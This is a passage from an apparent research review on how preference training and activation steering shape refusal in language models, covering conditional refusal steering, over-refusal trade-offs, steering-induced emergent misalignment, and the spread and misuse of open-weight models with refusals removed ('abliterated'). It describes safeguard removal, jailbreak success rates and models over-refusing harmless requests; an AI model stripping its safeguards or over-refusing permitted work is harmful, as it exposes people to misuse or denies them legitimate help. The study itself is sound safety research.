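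In the second study, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken particular values in three models. They started with 594 statements expressing values such as achievement or security, and had a language model write an opposing version of each. They used these pairs for DPO, with the opposing statement as the preferred one, and computed a steering vector from the average difference between the two statements in each pair. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models to rate the original statements as low in importance, which required no pairs.

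They tested the models on 2,838 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. After training against security, a model should shift some probability towards blaming that writer. The table shows the average shift in the expected direction, in per cent.

| | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
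|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ratings | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| DPO | 1.1 | −3.6 | 0.3 |
| Steering attention outputs | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Steering whole layers | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

DPO and steering both had almost no effect, or the wrong effect. The original statements must have contained usable information, because fine-tuning on ratings of them worked. The generated opposites may have been the problem, since an opposing statement can differ from the original in tone and plausibility as well as in the value. The test was also much further from the training data than in the first study, where the models were both trained and tested on mathematics. RLCD and CLAIR showed that better-constructed pairs can improve training, but neither showed that what a model learns from pairs will transfer to a task this different.

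### Abilities that training bypasses

Preference training can stop a model from doing something in two ways. It can delete the ability, so that the model would have to learn it again, or leave the ability in place and change the activations so that the model no longer uses it. Suppose part of a model produces insults whenever an activation's projection onto some direction exceeds 2, and rude prompts usually give 2.5. Training could alter the part that produces the insults or lower the projection to 1.5. The model would be equally polite either way, but in the second case it could still produce insults if something raised the projection above 2 again.

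The DPO loss doesn't distinguish between the two. It depends only on the probabilities of the answers, and once a pair's margin reaches 5, its gradient weight is below 0.01. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, even if a small change to the model would bring the rejected behaviour back. With a higher β, a smaller shift in the probabilities is enough to reach that margin.

The first detailed evidence came in 2024 from work on toxic language in GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B. DPO made both models much less toxic, but they kept the abilities they had acquired in pretraining. DPO had trained the models to bypass these abilities, and the researchers restored the toxic behaviour. The result shows that good behaviour after training is not evidence that an ability has been deleted. However, these were small models trained against one kind of behaviour, so preference training may still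 delete abilities in other cases.

The shared shift that Raina and colleagues measured is also consistent with bypassing, since a nearly constant change in activations can leave most of the earlier computation intact. They found the shift mainly in the upper layers, whereas *Alignment may be localized* reports that in at least one model the effects of preference training were concentrated in a few circuits in the middle layers. Both findings could be true, because the residual stream carries a change from a middle layer to all the later ones. A large shift near the end therefore doesn't show that training changed the parameters there.

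### Style and honesty in preference data

Ferrao and colleagues studied which concepts preference training relies on. They used sparse autoencoders whose features (dictionary entries) have readable descriptions. They froze Gemma 2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and trained a small adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO. The adapter uses the activation at one layer to determine which features to strengthen or weaken. Because the rest of the model was frozen, they could list everything the training changed.

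They sorted the features by description. Alignment features concerned ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and style features concerned lists, punctuation and other formatting. In the smaller model, the adapter reduced the share of alignment features among the active features by 44% and raised the share of style features by 155%. In the larger model, it reduced the alignment share by 54% and raised the style share by 256%.

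The researchers switched off the adapter's effect on one group of features at a time and measured the loss again to see which changes mattered for the training objective. A lower loss means a better fit to the preferences.

| Loss on preference data | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
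| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, removing the style changes undid 58% of the improvement, and removing the alignment changes undid about 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%, but removing both undid 45%. In that model, the two groups of changes seem to partly substitute for each other, so their separate figures understate their combined effect.

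The adapter is an imperfect substitute for ordinary preference training. With the adapter, the larger model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 76% to 0%, while a version that other researchers fully trained with SimPO scored 78%. The automatic sorting of features agreed only moderately to fairly well with human labels. UltraFeedback also covers a broad range of everyday requests, for which honesty or safety may rarely determine which answer is better.

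Even so, the result fits the linear model of spurious features. If the preferred answers in a collection are consistently better formatted, a model can lower its loss by learning the formatting. In pairs of refusals and compliant answers, the equivalent shortcut would be to learn the stock apology, which a model can do without getting better at recognising which requests to refuse.

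## Using the direction to control refusal

Preference training can teach a model to refuse one request and answer another that resembles it. Adding a refusal vector to every input makes the model more likely to refuse both. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee, Padhi and colleagues measured this effect in seven chat models. In Hermes 2 Pro, the vector raised the refusal rate from 19% to 98% for harmful requests, but also from 1% to 92% for harmless ones. A small Qwen model, steered the same way and asked to name two countries that use the euro, replied that it couldn't provide information about the request.

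Weaker steering does less damage but also improves safety less. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), increasing the steering strength raised Llama 2 7B's average safety score from 49.9% to 80.1%, but also raised its refusals of harmless but borderline requests from 60.1% to 76.0%. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for its own steering defence, and developers can adjust the balance by changing the strength. *Steer2Edit* also achieved a better trade-off by editing individual components of the model instead, reaching a safety score of 88.1% with 66.4% of the borderline requests refused. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from adding the vector indiscriminately.

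### Checking the request before steering

Lee and colleagues' solution, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses two vectors. A condition vector *c* represents a kind of request, such as a harmful one, and a behaviour vector *v* represents refusal. The model's activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* + *f*α*v*,

where α is the strength and *f* is either 1 or 0. To set *f*, the method computes the cosine similarity between *h* and its projection onto *c*, and compares the result with a threshold.

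Suppose *c* is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. A harmful request with the activation (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, so *f* is 1 and the model adds the refusal vector. A harmless request with the activation (1, 4) has a similarity of about 0.24, so *f* is 0 and the model doesn't add it. The model checks the similarity once, while processing the request, and if it exceeds the threshold, the model adds the vector at every token of the reply.

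Lee and colleagues built the two vectors from different kinds of pair. For the condition vector, they used prompt pairs, matching each of 4,050 harmful requests with a random harmless one. For the behaviour vector, they used response pairs. They took 100 harmless instructions, such as a request to explain dark matter, and followed each with 100 refusing and 100 compliant openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". Wang and Miehling got poor control from response pairs, but they read activations at the end of a finished reply. Lee and colleagues read them at the opening words, which may be why their vector was so effective at causing refusals.

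The test used 450 harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, a safety test set, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rates without steering, with constant steering and with conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46%, 100%, 91% | 0%, 96%, 2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46%, 77%, 70% | 1%, 46%, 2% |
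| OLMo 7B | 53%, 93%, 86% | 5%, 90%, 6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 36%, 99%, 88% | 0%, 95%, 7% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19%, 98%, 83% | 1%, 92%, 2% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 26%, 99%, 83% | 2%, 99%, 3% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81%, 84%, 87% | 3%, 81%, 3% |

Conditional steering kept most of the gain on harmful requests and avoided nearly all of the loss on harmless ones. The small Qwen model now attempted the question about the euro, although it wrongly listed the European Union as a country. Constant steering still made six of the seven models refuse more harmful requests than conditional steering did, presumably because the check missed some.

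The test was fairly easy. Its harmless requests came from the same collection as those used to build the condition vector, and a language model had written the harmful training requests as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts. Ordinary instructions also rarely resemble harmful ones, so the low refusal rates in the last column are weak evidence of how the model would handle requests like the one to kill a Python process.

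Developers can also use the method to restrict a model to one subject. If they reverse the comparison, the model refuses everything that does not match the condition, so a condition vector for health questions produces an assistant that answers only health questions. This also worked for kinds of request that the researchers had not used to build the vectors, such as gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted subject was distinctive. A model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to make a model refuse both legal and health questions.

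### Steering compared with a stock refusal

A method that already checks each request may not need steering, because the check could trigger a stock refusal instead. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared these two options in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running summary instead of using attention.

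Constant steering raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound harmful from 11% to 63% in one comparison and to 99% in another. Steering only when a detector flagged the request added no such refusals. It also cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%. But returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector flagged a request protected the model just as well.

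The same reasoning applies to CAST. A system that returned a stock refusal would decline every request that passes the threshold, whereas a steered model declines only those on which the vector works. Steering could still be preferable if it produced more helpful refusals, with a reason or an alternative, but refusal rates don't measure how helpful the refusals are.

Bosco and Srinivasan also found that amplifying the direction their detector used to recognise harmful requests did not control refusal, so they had to steer with a difference of means instead. This fits the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and it supports using one vector to decide when to steer and another to steer.

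### From text to images and video

Many models accept images as well as text, but developers usually give them little safety training on images because unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested whether a refusal direction computed from text alone could compensate for this limited training.

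Their first rule needs no separate condition vector:

*h*′ = *h* + α(*h* · *d*)*d*.

Here *d* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* · *d* is the activation's projection onto it. With α = 1, the rule doubles the projection. A projection of +2 becomes +4, which moves the activation towards refusal, and a projection of −2 becomes −4, which moves it towards an answer. The rule therefore strengthens whichever tendency is already present.

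In most layers, this made three models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. But it could also make a model refuse many safe images. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of them. This happened because both safe and unsafe images had large positive projections onto the text direction, which happened to align with something all images share.

To remove the shared part, the researchers ran randomly coloured images through the model, averaged the activations and subtracted the average from every image's activation. For example, if the projection is 5 for a safe image, 7 for an unsafe one and 6 on average for the coloured images, the subtraction leaves −1 for the safe image and +1 for the unsafe one.

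The final method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), steers only when this corrected projection is positive, so it pushes only towards refusal. It also sets the steering strength automatically, using two reference points computed from text, the average activation for refused requests and the average for answered ones. The added vector is as long as the distance from the image's activation to the nearer reference point.

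They asked five models to caption safe and unsafe images and counted the replies that matched a list of refusal phrases. Each cell gives the refusal rate before and after steering.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2%, 43.3% | 0.1%, 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2%, 68.1% | 0.1%, 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2%, 70.4% | 0.5%, 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2%, 78.5% | 0.1%, 2.2% |
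| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9%, 51.1% | 0.1%, 0.6% |

These are large gains for a method that uses no unsafe images. A competing method, which trains a classifier on multimodal safety data, made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones. However, InternVL refused to describe one in ten harmless pictures after steering, which few users would accept in a product. The correction for images was essential, since Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images without it.

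The direction also transferred to video. On a set of unsafe videos paired with innocent-looking prompts, steering raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

Four of the five models kept their scores on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. Qwen3.5's score fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to modest over-refusal, but Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe images in the captioning test. Either MMMU questions trigger the steering more often than the captioning photographs do, or the steering harms this model in some other way.

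### Refusal scores as monitors

A developer can also read a refusal signal without changing any activations. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) used such a signal to stop random sampling from undoing refusals.

Chat software often picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely. If a reply would begin with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2. High temperatures are useful for varied writing, but they also make the model more likely to start answering a request that it would normally refuse.

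The researchers recorded which requests seven models refused when the software always took the most probable token. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9% of these requests on average. The risk of a non-refusal is greater when a user can try repeatedly. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts.

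The main version of their method briefly generates the most probable reply and compares its opening with a list of known refusals. If the reply is a refusal, the software returns it. Otherwise, it discards that reply and samples another at the chosen temperature. This raised the share of refusals preserved to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for requests the model would answer.

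A second version usually skips the trial for such requests. A small classifier reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and estimates the probability that the most probable reply will be a refusal:

*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ is the logistic function from preference training, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples. If *s* is very high, the software returns the most probable reply, and if *s* is very low, it samples immediately. Only requests in between need the short trial. This version preserved refusals about as well and added at most 0.5% to the response time.

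Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the score ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time in all seven models. The information needed to predict refusal is therefore available before the model writes a word, which agrees with the earlier experiments on activations read just before the reply.

Howard and colleagues also tested a probe from other researchers that reads the same activation but was trained to detect harmful requests. It preserved a similar share of refusals. However, of the requests in one test set that the models would have answered, it diverted 61% to 77% away from random sampling, while the refusal score diverted hardly any. Detecting harmful requests is a different task from detecting refusals, and the difference matters most for harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

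The method preserves a model's existing decisions, including its mistaken refusals, so it adds no protection against harmful requests that the model would answer anyway. A harm score is more useful for catching those requests. Bosco and Srinivasan found that developers can transfer a detector based on such a score from one model to another. When they had few labelled examples for Falcon-Mamba, a detector transferred from Llama caught 11.4 percentage points more of the harmful requests than one trained on those examples alone, at the same false-alarm rate.

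### Steering against over-refusal

Developers can also steer in the opposite direction to make an overcautious model refuse fewer harmless requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on four small models and measured the effect on safety.

One method was designed to target only mistaken refusals. It compared harmless requests paired with refusals against a second set, which contained both harmless requests paired with helpful answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. Including correct refusals in the second set should stop the vector from representing a general tendency to refuse less.

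The table shows the results for the difference of means, before and after steering. The second column gives the share of difficult harmless requests that each model answered, and the last two give the share of replies to harmful requests that a safety classifier judged safe.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies, plain harmful requests | Safe replies, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
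| Llama 3.1 8B | 43%, 58% | 97%, 93% | 55%, 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52%, 86% | 88%, 86% | 60%, 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64%, 95% | 95%, 87% | 92%, 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35%, 54% | 92%, 96% | 60%, 44% |

In three of the four models, steering barely reduced safety on plain harmful requests. The reduction was much larger on jailbreak prompts, so a developer who tested only plain requests would miss it. In Llama 3.1, steering halved the share of safe replies while raising the share of harmless requests answered by 15 percentage points.

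Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in Qwen's activations. They found that harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will also make it more willing to answer harmful requests inside jailbreaks.

One of the five methods computes separate directions for mistaken and correct refusals, then removes their overlap before steering. In Llama 3.1, this raised the share of difficult harmless requests answered from 43% to 100%, while safe replies to jailbreaks fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 28 for the difference of means. The drop was also smaller than with the difference of means in the other three models, but safe replies still fell in all of them. Separating the directions better seems to make steering more efficient without solving the problem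 of disguised requests.

### Safety costs of steering other behaviours

Vectors for unrelated behaviours can weaken refusal too. In one example from *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model steered towards sycophancy still typically refused plain harmful requests, but two kinds of jailbreak worked better on it. Across the paper's tests, vectors pointing partly against the refusal direction systematically made attacks more successful.

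Developers may be able to prevent most of this loss of safety. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), the original vectors raised the success rate of attacks on a Qwen model of the same size by between 5.2 and 47.7 percentage points, depending on the attack. After the researchers removed a harmful component from the vectors, no attack's success rate rose by more than 4.2 points, even for types of attack they had not used to find the component. In more than two thirds of cases, the model was safer than without steering. These results are more encouraging than those on over-refusal, perhaps because sycophancy and refusal overlap only by accident, whereas a vector against over-refusal has to change refusal itself.

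Some steering vectors have far worse effects. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a vector derived from such a model can have the same effect on a model that has not been fine-tuned. On a set of harmful requests, Qwen3.5 27B gave coherent harmful replies 0% of the time normally, 19.8% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 23.3% with the vector. Steering also had a worse effect than fine-tuning in the other five models tested.

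These vectors came from coding examples, not from refusals, and vectors derived from training on secure code had no comparable effect. The finding is therefore not evidence that ordinary refusal steering makes models malicious. It is also unclear how broad the misalignment is. Both of the main test sets contain only requests that a safe model should refuse, so a vector that only weakened refusal would also raise the scores. Testing with questions that a safe model would answer, such as requests for ordinary medical advice, would better show whether the vector also changes the model's goals.

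### Loss of general ability

Steering can also make a model less capable. In his retest of contrastive activation addition, Raj measured how much ability models lost for each gain in behaviour. He considered 56 cases, covering four models, seven behaviours and both directions of steering, and eight of them concern refusal.

For each case, he looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the drop in scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then checked the chosen settings on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

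| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable setting | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Under the strictest budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from lost ability. Some of those losses may not be real. Raj required statistical confidence that each loss was within the budget, and a 1-point loss is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions per test.

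Steering that stayed within the 3-point budget on three tests still lowered scores on school mathematics problems by about 10 points on average. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Steering also made some replies go on without end in 12 of 288 sets of written replies. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, and subtracting the refusal vector was the cause in seven of them.

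Such losses may occur partly because a steering vector changes thousands of numbers at once, many of them unrelated to the intended behaviour. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, studied this on ordinary tasks, not refusal. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B scored 70.5% without steering and 73.7% when they steered all 128 numbers in one attention component. Steering a single well-chosen number gave 74.5%, while steering some of the others lowered the score. Part of that advantage may be luck, since 74.5% was the best result from about 32 numbers tried. Their full method changes at most 100 numbers and beat several established methods across their tasks. Changing so few may not be enough to control refusal, because refusal signals may be spread over many more.

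### Use in products

No developer appears to have documented using refusal steering in a released product. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes the nearest example, an experimental tool at the financial software company Ramp that lets people explore how steering changes a model's replies. The tool has no particular connection with refusal.

Companies that run hosted models could use steering without announcing it, since they control the activations. But they already have simpler options, such as a classifier that blocks a request or passes it to another model. A classifier doesn't need access to activations, and Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison suggests that steering would add little to the protection it provides. Steering is more useful when a developer wants to adjust an open-weight model quickly, without collecting training data, and can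 test it thoroughly afterwards.

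## Removal of refusal from open-weight models

Access to an open-weight model's parameters lets developers steer it, but it also lets anyone who downloads the model remove most of its refusals with little compute. Users of hosted models can't do this because they don't have the parameters. Many people have altered open-weight models in this way and put the results online.

### How many altered models there are

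The available counts come mainly from Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 such models in July 2026. Their uploaders had tagged them with terms such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a common term for models whose refusals have been removed. In May of that year, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

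Tags don't distinguish original models from copies. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed count for the company 10a Labs in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. They searched Hugging Face for relevant uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. It rejected 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360. Only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and the rest were either training datasets or blends of several models. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain.

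An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), counted 11,598 models without safeguards by tracing which models and datasets others were derived from. The researchers tested a random sample of 84, and all lacked safeguards. But the total includes models that never had refusals to remove, such as the original Mistral 7B, which alone had more than 19 million downloads.

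Altered models don't always comply with unsafe requests. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which uncensored models answered 74.1% of them. Many altered models are also small by current standards. In the 10a Labs count, 41% of the uploads have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Production of models with refusal removed rose sharply after November 2025, when a developer released software that automates the process. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 new original models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The developer told the Financial Times that people had used the software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to the newspaper's investigation, reprinted in The Irish Times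 as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

### Platform rules and government responses

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether the policy covers a model that answers every request. Lin and colleagues treat uploading any uncensored model as a violation, but Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for attacks.

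Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven. In 2025, Lin and colleagues wrote that it acted only when users reported a model. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had explicitly advertised this version for offensive hacking. Other altered models from the same uploader stayed online, including another version of GLM-5.3. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and left others.

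Taking down an original also leaves its copies in place. Each original in the 10a Labs count had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, mostly under other people's accounts. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Copying is much more concentrated than production, however, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. A platform could therefore reduce the supply more by acting against a few large copiers than by pursuing a thousand producers. Even this has limits, since one of the three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face but other people's copies of its 936 uploads remain available.

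Other companies have mostly defended their existing policies. Google told the Financial Times that refusal removal is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own models before release. GitHub, a software-sharing site, bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because the code has educational value.

Model licences can also restrict what people do with altered models. Lin and colleagues studied web applications running on uncensored models and found that at least 25.5% of the open models behind them were being used in breach of their licences. Laws against fraud, hacking and child sexual abuse material apply to the use of any model, altered or not. The law firm Akerman recommends that organisations running downloaded models rely on internal controls, including controls on who can modify the model, instead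 of the refusals trained into it.

In April 2026, a research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security demonstrated altered models to members of the US House of Representatives. NPR notes that anyone can download some of the software from ordinary public websites, though one of the members, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that it was available on "kind of the black market". The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government, recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before releasing it, and notes that platforms can limit access to models trained for harmful purposes.

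Some companies sell access to altered models. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, described a California start-up that at the end of August launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. In October, Wright reported that the company had added a cheaper version. Such a service lets people use altered models that they couldn't run themselves. But its operator could monitor customers or cut them off, which nobody can do once a model is running on a user's own computer.

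### Legitimate uses

Security testing is the most common justification for altered models. Testers need to attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and a model that refuses to write attack code is of little help. The German technology site heise online acknowledges both this benefit and the new risk of misuse. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the consortium that held the demonstration for lawmakers, told NPR that police could use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

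The developer of the automated software argues that a model is a tool, much like a search engine, and that a handful of large companies shouldn't decide what it may output. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that the developer also claims most demand comes from legitimate research. The same article quotes the ethicist Catherine Flick, who thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

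Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, of which 37% were general chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools. GPT-5 classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve either good or bad purposes. These figures can't show whether most use is legitimate, because criminals have little reason to publish their software and most private users never publish anything.

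### Documented misuse

Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models. These offered services including sexual role-play, some of which involved child sexual abuse, and help with hacking and malicious code. They also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal services. In September 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the security company Sophos had found a subscription service on a hacking forum that could generate malware. This shows that criminals will pay for a model that doesn't refuse, but a seller could offer such a model without removing refusals from an open-weight model, for example by building on one that never had them.

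There is less evidence of use by terrorists. NPR reported that a user in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The claim shows interest in such models, but not that the answers were correct or that anyone acted on them.

Altered models can expose the people who download them to malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two contained a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer, and the other three were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four of the five had names advertising them as abliterated or uncensored. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to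 KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but one of the files was still available on another platform. There were probably fewer infections than downloads, since downloading a model doesn't necessarily run the hidden program.

### Warnings based on tests

Most of the alarm about altered models comes from tests of what they will or can do. The Financial Times and the security company Alice got altered models to respond to requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes a study in which researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that altered models have almost no safeguards.

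These tests show that altered models will answer dangerous questions, but not how much the answers would help someone who already has a search engine and a library. The evidence of practical help is stronger for hacking, because researchers can run the code a model writes and see whether it works.

In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to break into it. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other testers also found the model capable. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least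 once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against the most urgent warnings, but a month is a short time, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

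### The marginal-risk argument

Researchers who publish a way to remove refusals have to consider its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. For the refusal direction, the argument that this risk is small has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The models' weights (their parameters) are already public, so their developers can't stop people from changing them.
2. People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.
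3. Publishing the refusal direction therefore adds little risk.

Arditi and colleagues accept that their method makes refusals somewhat easier to remove, but don't think it substantially changes the risk of releasing a model's weights. They cite earlier work that removed refusals by fine-tuning, and describe the consequences of a successful attack on the chat assistants of 2024 as modest. They also hope that showing how vulnerable open models are will contribute to the debate about responsible release.

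Both premises are true. Garcia and colleagues found a producer who had been removing refusals by fine-tuning since January 2024, months before the paper appeared. But the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nearly everyone who wants a model without refusals would have obtained one anyway. If fine-tuning is too expensive or difficult for some of them, an easier method adds to the risk even though it makes nothing new possible.

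The method is easier because it needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, which some people might be unable or unwilling to collect. Financial Times journalists removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. Research cited by NPR found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods on Hugging Face.

Whether publishing the direction caused the increase is less clear. Production jumped when the automated software appeared, more than a year after the paper. The software depends on the published research, but difficulty of use seems to have been the greater obstacle for most people.

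More producers also don't necessarily mean more misuse, because one altered copy can serve any number of users. New applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the automated software existed, and Garcia and colleagues link it to models becoming easier to install. This supports the marginal-risk argument, because much of the growth in use would probably have happened without removal becoming easier.

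Easy removal of refusal may matter more for how soon an altered version of a model appears. The software's developer said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Fine-tuning takes more work, so without the easier method, altered versions of new models might appear later, giving defenders more time to prepare.

A stronger objection is that open-weight models are becoming more capable, so the same increase in misuse does more harm. If easier removal leads to 5% more attacks, and a new model makes each attack ten times as damaging, the added harm is ten times as large. Arditi and colleagues warned that the harm from misuse could rise dramatically as models gain the ability to act in the world.

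Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best ones it tested in mid-2026 trailed the leading hosted models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's CAISI then found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was better at developing exploits than GLM-5.2, one of the best open-weight models in the UK tests.

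For some of these models, though, removing refusals makes little difference because the refusals were already weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again. The marginal-risk argument is convincing for models like these, whose risk comes mainly from the decision to release such a capable model, but much less so for a capable model whose refusals are otherwise hard to get around.

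Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about altered models. He said he would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions, so that users could customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If refusals are easy to remove, developers can try to ensure that the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) argued that safety work on open models must start with filtering the training data, because their developers can't place safeguards between the model and its user. OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data for its GPT-OSS models.

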